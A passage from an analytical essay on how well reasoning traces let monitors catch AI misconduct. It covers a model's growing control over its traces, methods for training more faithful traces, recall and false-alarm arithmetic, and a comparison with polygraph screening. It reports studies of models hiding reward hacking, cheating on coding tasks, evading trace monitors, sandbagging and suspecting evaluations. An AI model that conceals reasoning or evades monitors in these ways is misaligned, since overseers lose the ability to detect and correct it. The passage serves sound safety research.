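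The gap didn't close in two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other involving health questions to which the researchers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion, much as the payroll manager's explanation did. Astra's visible answers, though, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. Traces disclosed more than visible answers in most of the hint experiments, but a monitor can't assume they always will.

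Astra could sometimes evade monitors that read its traces when testers told it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it had to write down to complete a task.

### OpenAI's explanation and the doubts about it

OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model's control over its trace grew during reinforcement learning, the reverse of what the March study had found in an open model. OpenAI does not yet have a full explanation. It is fairly confident that significant direct grading of traces did not cause the increase, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not. It did find that control grew along with the ability to work without a trace.

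That last finding makes it harder to rule out the architecture as a factor. The November study found that some architectural changes help models work without a trace. If Astra has such a design, and if being able to work without a trace loosens the constraints on what a model writes in one, the design could have contributed indirectly. OpenAI has reported only a correlation, which is consistent with this explanation, but no one has shown that it is correct.

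The November study is also more pessimistic than the March one about training. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can both increase control. They conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as developers build more intelligent systems. But they describe control and silent work as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. The forecast is therefore extrapolated from two related abilities, and gives little indication of how fast monitoring will get worse.

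*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI plays down how much monitorability it has lost. OpenAI's main defence of the release is that Astra behaved better than Sol in conduct tests. But Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour but did not consider them substantial evidence either way. Relying on good conduct to make up for less readable traces is uncomfortable when the model so often suspects a test.

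OpenAI says that similar losses in future models would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The trend has continued since. In a November statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitors in some tests.

The same thing seems to be happening at Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December, says that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning that never reaches the trace. Kaplan added that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its traces better than earlier Claude models. He still expects monitoring to help catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as tampering with evaluations, as long as monitors become more capable along with the models.

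### People's reasons are trained too

A supporter of the argument from testimony can reply that people also learn which reasons to give. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves to others and to persuade them. On this view, a person usually reaches a conclusion by intuition and then looks for reasons that others will accept. The payroll manager has often heard colleagues accept experience as a reason for hiring someone, but never a shared love of boats. Years of such reactions work rather like a reward for acceptable explanations.

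Mercier and Sperber think reasons are still useful because people judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own, so a discussion can reach a good conclusion even when every speaker is biased. The equivalent for traces would be a monitor that judges a model's reasoning more strictly than the model does. Developers can't assume a monitor will do this, since traces made a monitor miss more violations in the AISI test.

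There is also direct evidence that an audience changes what people say. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviews experiments in which participants expected to justify their judgments to someone. Participants who knew that person's views in advance tended to shift towards them. Those who didn't know the views and had not yet made up their minds were more likely to consider several sides and look for flaws in their own thinking. Those who had already committed themselves mostly looked for ways to defend their decision.

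A grader that consistently penalises certain remarks is like an audience whose views are known, so the result Baker and colleagues found is not unique to machines. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote much shorter traces when it had information that a monitor would read them, even without further training. Lerner and Tetlock's review also suggests giving the model as little information as possible about what a monitor would approve.

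The comparison works less well when it comes to scale. The manager answers to colleagues, a boss, friends, and perhaps a tribunal. These audiences want different things, which limits how far the manager can adapt to any one of them. A model in training may have only one grader, and every copy of the model shares what it learns. A company that coaches one manager badly can still learn something from the others, but a training run that makes a model's traces less informative affects every trace the new version writes.

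Knowledge about traces also goes out of date faster than knowledge about witnesses. A developer that measured how well it could monitor GPT-5.6 Sol and assumed the result held for GPT-6 Astra would have been badly misled.

### Training traces to be more informative

A developer can use the same control over every copy to make traces better. Two groups published methods for this in 2026, and both tested them on open models.

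Hase and Potts (2026) built on the hint experiment in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. One model answered a question that contained a cue. A second model, the simulator, read the first model's trace and predicted how it would answer the same question without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to write one from which the simulator predicted correctly. Training then made the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

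This method rewards the trace directly, which is what Baker and colleagues warned about. But the reward depends on whether the trace matches the model's measured behaviour, so the model loses points if its trace omits a real influence. It also loses points if the trace reports an influence that wasn't there, because the simulator will then predict a change that doesn't happen.

The method worked well for cues. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it raised a monitor's recall from 12% to 87% for GPT-OSS-120B, with a false alarm rate below 3%. A monitor that saw only the answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the traces. The training didn't make the model any less deferential. In one example, a user said she thought it was fine that she had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving. The trained model argued in its trace that it was wrong, then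 wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and agreed with her.

The training worked much less well for cues that count against an answer. Hase and Potts measured success with the geometric mean of the monitor's recall and the share of innocent cases it didn't flag. For the large Qwen3 model, this score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A hiring model trained like this might therefore disclose that sailing helped Ward's application, but not that a remark in Price's file hurt Price's. Learning to disclose cues also didn't carry over to the study's other test, in which a simulator predicted answers to more varied questions.

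Anwar and colleagues used a method that needs neither cues nor a monitor. They rewarded a trace for being informative about the answer that followed it. For each question, the model writes several traces and answers. The reward for a trace is

reward = log(probability of the answer given its own trace / average probability of that answer across all the traces),

divided by the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the hiring model writes four traces, and the probabilities of the one-token answer "Ward" after them are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so a trace that gave 0.9 and did lead to "Ward" earns log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. If all four had given 0.9, each would earn nothing, because the company could have predicted the answer equally well from any of them.

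The training focuses on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model if the answers that follow a given trace change, which discourages it from developing a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to evade one. This fits the lesson from Lerner and Tetlock's review.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose traces they had deliberately damaged. In the model trained to write less, it restored 56% of the lost quality on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it restored only 24% of the lost quality. A harder test used a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor.

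| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the model cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Attempts that solved the task properly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarm rate | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85 attempts in 100 to about 17. Much of that improvement came from the model cheating far less often, and the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the cheating that remained. In a LessWrong summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) say the method also improved the traces of a third damaged model, which they had trained on synthetic documents.

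A trace can score well under this reward by predicting the answer without revealing what caused it. For example, three paragraphs praising Ward's payroll experience predict "Ward" very well. The sailing line is in the file every time the model writes a trace, so a trace that mentions it gets no more reward than one that doesn't, as long as both lead to "Ward" with equal confidence. The method can strengthen the connection between a trace and the answer, but it doesn't specifically reward disclosing a hidden influence. Hase and Potts's method does, but only for influences that a developer has thought of and can remove.

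## What verbalization rate is high enough

Hase and Potts's training raised a monitor's recall from 12% to 87% on one set of questions. Whether 87% is enough depends on what a developer wants from the traces. Monitoring can save more money than it costs even at 12% recall, but 87% is far too low for a developer to rely on a trace to clear a single high-stakes action.

The arithmetic needs five quantities:

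- *p*, the base rate: the share of all cases in which the behaviour occurs
- *v*, the verbalization rate: the share of those cases in which the trace mentions it
- *m*: the chance that the monitor notices a mention
- *r* = *v* × *m*, the monitor's recall
- *f*, the false alarm rate: the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags

If the hiring model's reasoning trace mentions sailing in 25% of the cases where sailing decided the outcome, and the monitor detects 80% of those mentions, the monitor's recall is 25% × 80% = 20%. A 2025 workshop paper, *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, uses information theory to derive the same two requirements, that the trace mentions the deciding factor and that the monitor detects the mention.

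Setting *r* equal to *v* × *m* assumes that a case the trace doesn't mention never raises an alarm. That assumption is about right for the sailing line, but it makes *r* too low for some kinds of cheating.

### Discovering a bad habit

A developer who wants to know whether a model ever does something needs only one catch. Suppose the behaviour occurs *n* times, and the monitor has the same chance *r* of catching it each time, regardless of what happened the other times. The chance of at least one catch is then

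1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

At a recall of 25%, the chance of detecting the behavior at least once is 25% with one case and 94% with ten. Even at a recall of 5%, the chance reaches 95% after 59 cases. A low verbalization rate is therefore tolerable during testing, when a developer can run the model thousands of times and a single miss does no harm.

But *n* is the number of cases of the behaviour, and those may be rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, it takes about 10,000 traces to find ten cases. Over those traces, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms and two or three correct ones, and someone would have to tell them apart.

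The formula also fails if cases aren't independent. Suppose traces always mention a quarter of behaviour types and never mention the rest. The average rate is still 25%, but the chance of ever discovering a given habit is also 25%, however often it recurs. If the hiring model's preference for sailors is one of the hidden types, the monitor will miss it every time. Less extreme differences between types also push the chance below the formula's figure, and such differences are common in practice. In the diagnosis study by Bürger and colleagues, traces almost never gave the patient's sex as a factor, so reading more of them wouldn't have helped.

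Finding and fixing bad habits can also lower the rate. Suppose a model has four equally common bad habits and its traces mention only one, so *v* is 25%. If the developer finds that habit and trains it away, *v* falls to zero, even though the traces mention the other three no less often than before. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) warns of this selection effect. If developers keep fixing the problems their monitors find, the remaining problems will tend to be ones the monitors can't find.

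### Trusting a clean trace

Before letting an AI agent carry out an action, a developer may want to know how much safer the action is because the monitor found nothing in the trace. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the behaviour occurred anyway:

P(behaviour | clean trace) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The top line is the share of cases that the monitor missed. The bottom line adds the innocent cases that it correctly passed.

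If the base rate is 1%, 100 of 10,000 cases involve the behaviour. If the monitor detects every mention of it and has a false alarm rate of 1%, then at a verbalization rate of 25% it misses 75 of those cases and passes 9,801 of the other 9,900. The chance that a case it passes involves the behaviour is 75 in 9,876, or 0.76%, barely below the base rate. At a verbalization rate of 95%, that chance is 0.05%. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 requires a verbalization rate of about 99%.

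When false alarms are rare, a clean trace multiplies a small risk by roughly 1 − *r*, where *r* is recall. Cutting the risk tenfold requires 90% recall, and cutting it a hundredfold requires 99%. At Hase and Potts's 87%, a clean trace would cut the risk by a factor of almost eight. The monitor's mistakes also lower recall. If traces mention the behaviour 99% of the time and the monitor notices 95% of those mentions, recall is only 94%.

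A recall of 99% is also hard to demonstrate. To show it with 95% confidence, a developer needs 299 known cases and a monitor that catches every one, because a monitor with a recall of exactly 99% would catch all 299 about 5% of the time. The cases also have to involve the behaviour the developer is worried about, and few developers will have 299 real examples of behaviour such as an AI agent sabotaging its employer.

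Reading more traces doesn't necessarily make up for a low verbalization rate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the hiring model favours people from the directors' social circle, and that traces would reveal a quarter of such biases and never reveal the others. If a thousand clean traces ruled out the kind that traces reveal, the auditor's estimate would fall from 10% to 7.7%, and more clean traces would not lower it further.

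### Omissions that give themselves away

A monitor can sometimes detect what a trace leaves out. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gave models maths problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, so a model that got the right answer had almost certainly used the clue. A detector built on OpenAI's o3 received the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the model had solved the problem honestly.

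The detector caught 99.3% of the cases in which a model used a clue, and passed 96.2% of honest solutions. Models often failed to mention the easiest clues, which they could understand without writing anything down, but the detector still caught 99% of those cases. It presumably caught them because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks odd without the working that should lead to it.

If *u* is the chance that the monitor flags a case the trace doesn't mention, recall becomes

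*r* = *vm* + (1 − *v*)*u*.

With a verbalization rate of 25%, a monitor that notices every mention and flags half of the unmentioned cases has a recall of 62.5%. METR's detector did well enough to be reassuring. With a base rate of 1 in 100, a clean verdict from it would lower the risk to about 1 in 13,600.

METR's conditions suited the detector because a model that relied on a clue could not have reached the answer legitimately without it. In the hiring case, payroll experience is an adequate reason for choosing Ward, so the trace has no gap for a monitor to notice, and *u* is close to zero. A developer can therefore expect more from monitors when the behaviour replaces work that the trace should contain than when it only sways a judgement.

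### Paying for itself

A company might accept that monitoring will miss most cases, as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. Let *B* be the benefit of each catch after paying for its investigation, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *K* the cost of reading one trace. Monitoring brings in *prB* per case on average and costs (1 − *p*)*fC* + *K*, so it pays when

*r* > ((1 − *p*)*fC* + *K*) / (*pB*).

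Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, the false alarm rate is 1%, a false alarm costs $50, reading a trace costs $0.10, and a catch is worth $5,000. The threshold verbalization rate is then ($0.4995 + $0.10) / $5, or about 12%.

At a recall of 25%, a million cases would yield 250 catches worth $1.25 million. False alarms would cost about $500,000 and reading would cost $100,000. The company would gain about $650,000, even though the monitor would miss 750 cases and only about 1 in 41 of its flags would be correct.

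The threshold is very sensitive to these invented values, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Change | Recall needed |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 3% |
| False alarm rate of 5% | 52% |
| Base rate of 1% | 1.2% |
| Base rate of 0.01% | 120%, so monitoring never pays |
| Catch worth $50,000 | 1.2% |

In the original example, false alarms account for about five sixths of the cost, so a company could gain more by reducing its monitor's false alarms than by raising its model's verbalization rate.

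If catastrophes have a base rate of one in a million but preventing one is worth $1 billion, monitoring pays for itself at any recall above 0.06%. A monitor could therefore be an excellent investment and still provide almost no assurance that the next action is safe.

The harm from false alarms may be hard to quantify. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) instead caps false alarms and looks for the highest recall within that limit. It also notes that misuse is rare in the real world but common in benchmarks. If a company's staff can review only 1,000 false alarms per million cases, the false alarm rate can't exceed about 0.1%. Recall measured at a 1% false alarm rate then no longer applies, because a monitor set to raise fewer false alarms will usually miss more real cases.

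### The recall that traces add

Most developers can monitor an agent's actions without reading its traces. The cost formula therefore compares the recall that traces add with the false alarms and reading they add.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested monitors on models that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. On one benchmark, with the reasoning hidden and a false alarm rate of 2%, one monitor caught 61% of the cheating by one group of models and 86% by another model, so traces could have added at most 39 and 14 points. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), adding GPT-5's traces raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80% at a false alarm rate of 5%. Because this 28-point gain brought no extra false alarms, the only added cost is reading the traces. With the illustrative prices and base rate above, a gain of 2 points would have covered that cost.

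The gain also depends on which cases of misconduct the traces reveal. Suppose a monitor that sees only actions catches 60% of misconduct, and one that reads only traces catches 25%. If their catches are independent, the traces add a quarter of the remaining 40%, or 10 points. They add nothing if they reveal only misconduct the action monitor already catches, and the full 25 points if they reveal only misconduct it misses. A developer therefore can't tell from the verbalization rate alone how much reading traces would help. The hiring model's only action is to name an applicant, so almost anything a monitor learns about a single decision has to come from the trace.

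### The polygraph comparison

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), a report by a committee of scientists, examines whether US agencies should use polygraphs to screen staff for spies. Its best-known example imagines 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. The examiner can use a sensitive threshold or a strict one. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the committee's figures.

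| | Sensitive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Spies among those who fail | 1 in 201 | About 1 in 20 |
| Spies among those who pass | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

With the strict threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly. But passing it only lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245. The council concluded that the Department of Energy faced an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies.

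A developer monitoring traces for rare misconduct faces the same trade-off, but a false alarm about a model may only mean rerunning a task, whereas one about an employee can end a career. Moving from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches 6 more spies and produces 1,559 more false alarms. At $50 per false alarm, the change would be worthwhile if each extra catch were worth more than about $13,000.

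Positive results from a monitor are also easier to check than those from a polygraph. The council pointed out that doctors use imperfect tests for rare diseases when a more accurate test can check the positive results, and that no such follow-up existed for the polygraph. With a model, an investigator can delete a line from the file and run the model again, or compare the trace with the computer's logs.

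OpenAI has built its monitoring in stages for this reason. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), the first screen uses little compute and checks a model's internal activity for warning signs, with false alarms acceptable at this stage. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's conversations, reasoning and tool use, and another agent investigates what the reviewer flags, running code if necessary. Reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's leading models and traffic from its internal use of Codex go straight to the reviewer.

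Follow-up tests reduce false alarms but can't recover cases that the first stage missed. In the example of a million cases, the monitor raised 250 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. A follow-up test that confirmed 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones would leave 225 real and about 100 false. Most of the remaining alarms would be worth acting on, but recall would drop from 25% to 22.5%. OpenAI partly addresses misses by also sending for review a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen. This can help estimate how much the screen misses, though a reviewer that relies on traces will still overlook influences that don't appear in them.

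The council also worried that agencies overconfident in polygraphs would relax their other precautions. A developer that kept fewer logs because its model's reasoning traces showed no problems would be making the same mistake.

### What researchers consider sufficient

Yanda Chen and colleagues drew a similar distinction from their 2025 hint experiments. They concluded that monitoring traces was unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic behaviour reliably, at least on tasks that don't require a trace, but that it could still help developers notice bad behaviour during training and testing. The discovery formula supports both conclusions. If the rates they measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 carried over and cases were independent, a perfect monitor would have only a 25% or 39% chance of catching a behaviour that occurred once, but a 94% or 99% chance of catching at least one instance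 of a behaviour that occurred ten times.

The formulas also support Guan and colleagues' view that full faithfulness is too strict a requirement, since none of them requires a trace to report everything that influenced an answer. A trace can provide reassurance about sabotage even if it omits most of a model's reasoning, but it must almost never omit the sabotage itself.

Schulz's roadmap explains how a developer might justify that much confidence. It concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz proposes an argument in two parts:

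1. Without its trace, the model is not capable of causing the catastrophe.
2. If the model uses its trace to work out how, the monitor will catch it.

Schulz doesn't require complete faithfulness either. A trace may contain irrelevant reasoning, and the model may think silently about harmless things, as long as it can't do the reasoning needed to cause a catastrophe without the monitor noticing. By this standard, the average verbalization rate in hint experiments matters much less, because most of those hints can influence the model's answers without any written reasoning.

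The first part of the argument, that dangerous actions need a trace, has to hold for almost every dangerous action. Suppose 5% of the model's dangerous actions don't need a trace, and the monitor catches 99.5% of the others. It misses the 5% and about another 0.5%, so its recall is about 94.5%. Schulz says a separate safety case has to cover any route to catastrophe that bypasses readable reasoning.

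Testing what a model can do without its trace is also difficult. A model might look more capable than it is by using its visible reply as working notes, or less capable by deliberately underperforming. Schulz thought in 2025 that models probably couldn't build a bioweapon or escape from a server without writing out intermediate steps. Models can now do considerably more without writing out steps, which supports Dhoot's conclusion that a safety case based on traces applies only to a particular model.

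For the second part, Schulz wants developers to help the model evade the monitor. They would explain how the monitor works, suggest ways to disguise reasoning, and give the model private space to plan. If the model still can't hide what it is doing, they can be more confident in the monitor. But enough reinforcement learning can teach a model to evade monitors completely, so developers also have to estimate whether ordinary training put similar pressure on the model to evade them.

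### From hints to misconduct

Most published verbalization rates come from tests that use harmless hints, and it isn't clear that they apply to misconduct. Polygraph research had the same problem, because nearly all of it tested people who had committed mock crimes. The National Research Council judged that this research almost certainly overstated the polygraph's accuracy in real use. Verbalization rates measured with hints could be either too high or too low for misconduct.

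Models might mention misconduct more often than hints because misconduct takes more reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argued that planning how to strike without getting caught takes far more reasoning than using an easy hint. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, similarly found that in studies of cheating, models often reveal their intentions when the cheating takes several steps but often don't when it is simple.

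*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It tested seven reasoning models on everyday choices, ratings (of job applicants and essays, for example), hard exam questions, and coding. Each task included an irrelevant detail that could change the answer. In one version, the detail was a passing remark or an unexplained pattern. In the other, the instructions told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had.

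When the model had instructions to hide the influence, the monitor detected 60% to 94% of the changed answers, because the instructions tended to show up in the trace. When the same detail only nudged the model, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third, and high in both conditions in the fourth. If misconduct resembles a deliberate plan, rates measured with hints may underestimate how often a monitor would detect it.

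But much misconduct may resemble the nudge. For everyday choices, the monitor detected only 16% of the nudges, even though it knew exactly which detail to look for. Adding an ordinary instruction that a developer might use to keep irrelevant details out of a decision lowered this to 5%, but the details still influenced the answers. If a company told its hiring model to consider only skills and experience, the model might therefore stop mentioning sailing but still favour sailors. Making the nudge harder to work out raised detection from 12% to 51%, but the monitor still missed about half of the changed answers.

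Verbalization rates for hints will be too optimistic for misconduct that a model learned in training and that nothing in the prompt points to. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models on the same tasks, one with a correct reward and the other with a flawed reward. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the flawed reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people had liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini.

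The models trained with flawed rewards learned the rewarded behaviour in 87% of cases on average, but a monitor reading their traces flagged only 18% of those cases. Some models wrote about staying within the word limit and then gave answers three times that long. Yan and Hewitt, whose models were given no hint, point out that monitoring is easier in a hint experiment because models often mention the hint in their traces and the monitor can recognise it.

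These results don't show that the misconduct would go undetected in practice. The monitor had only the question, the intended goal and the trace, and anyone with access to the answer could have counted the words. The preference for Gemini would be much harder to spot in a single answer. It is also closer to the hiring case, and the monitor scored close to zero on it.

Models may also be less likely to disclose serious misconduct than minor faults. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models tools for reporting their own flattery, cheating and bias. When using the tools was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases they should have. They never reported the most severe cases, even under more pressure to use the tools. Reporting oneself to a monitor is different from mentioning something in a trace, so these aren't verbalization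 rates. But if traces follow the same pattern, an average verbalization rate over all misconduct would overstate the rate for the most serious cases.

Korbak and colleagues warn that a model that detects someone reading its traces could have a reason to hide its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra already writes less in some tests when it knows about a monitor, and Financial Express reports that some of the model's successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. Only the model's actions or internal activity could have revealed those attacks.

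*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) recommends using scores from ordinary tasks alongside tests on models deliberately trying to evade the monitor. A developer who wants to use the formulas should likewise measure recall on the kind of misconduct they are worried about, with the model and instructions they plan to deploy. Until then, a rate measured with harmless hints can serve as a provisional estimate, but the developer should check whether the decision would be the same at a true rate of 5% as at 94%.
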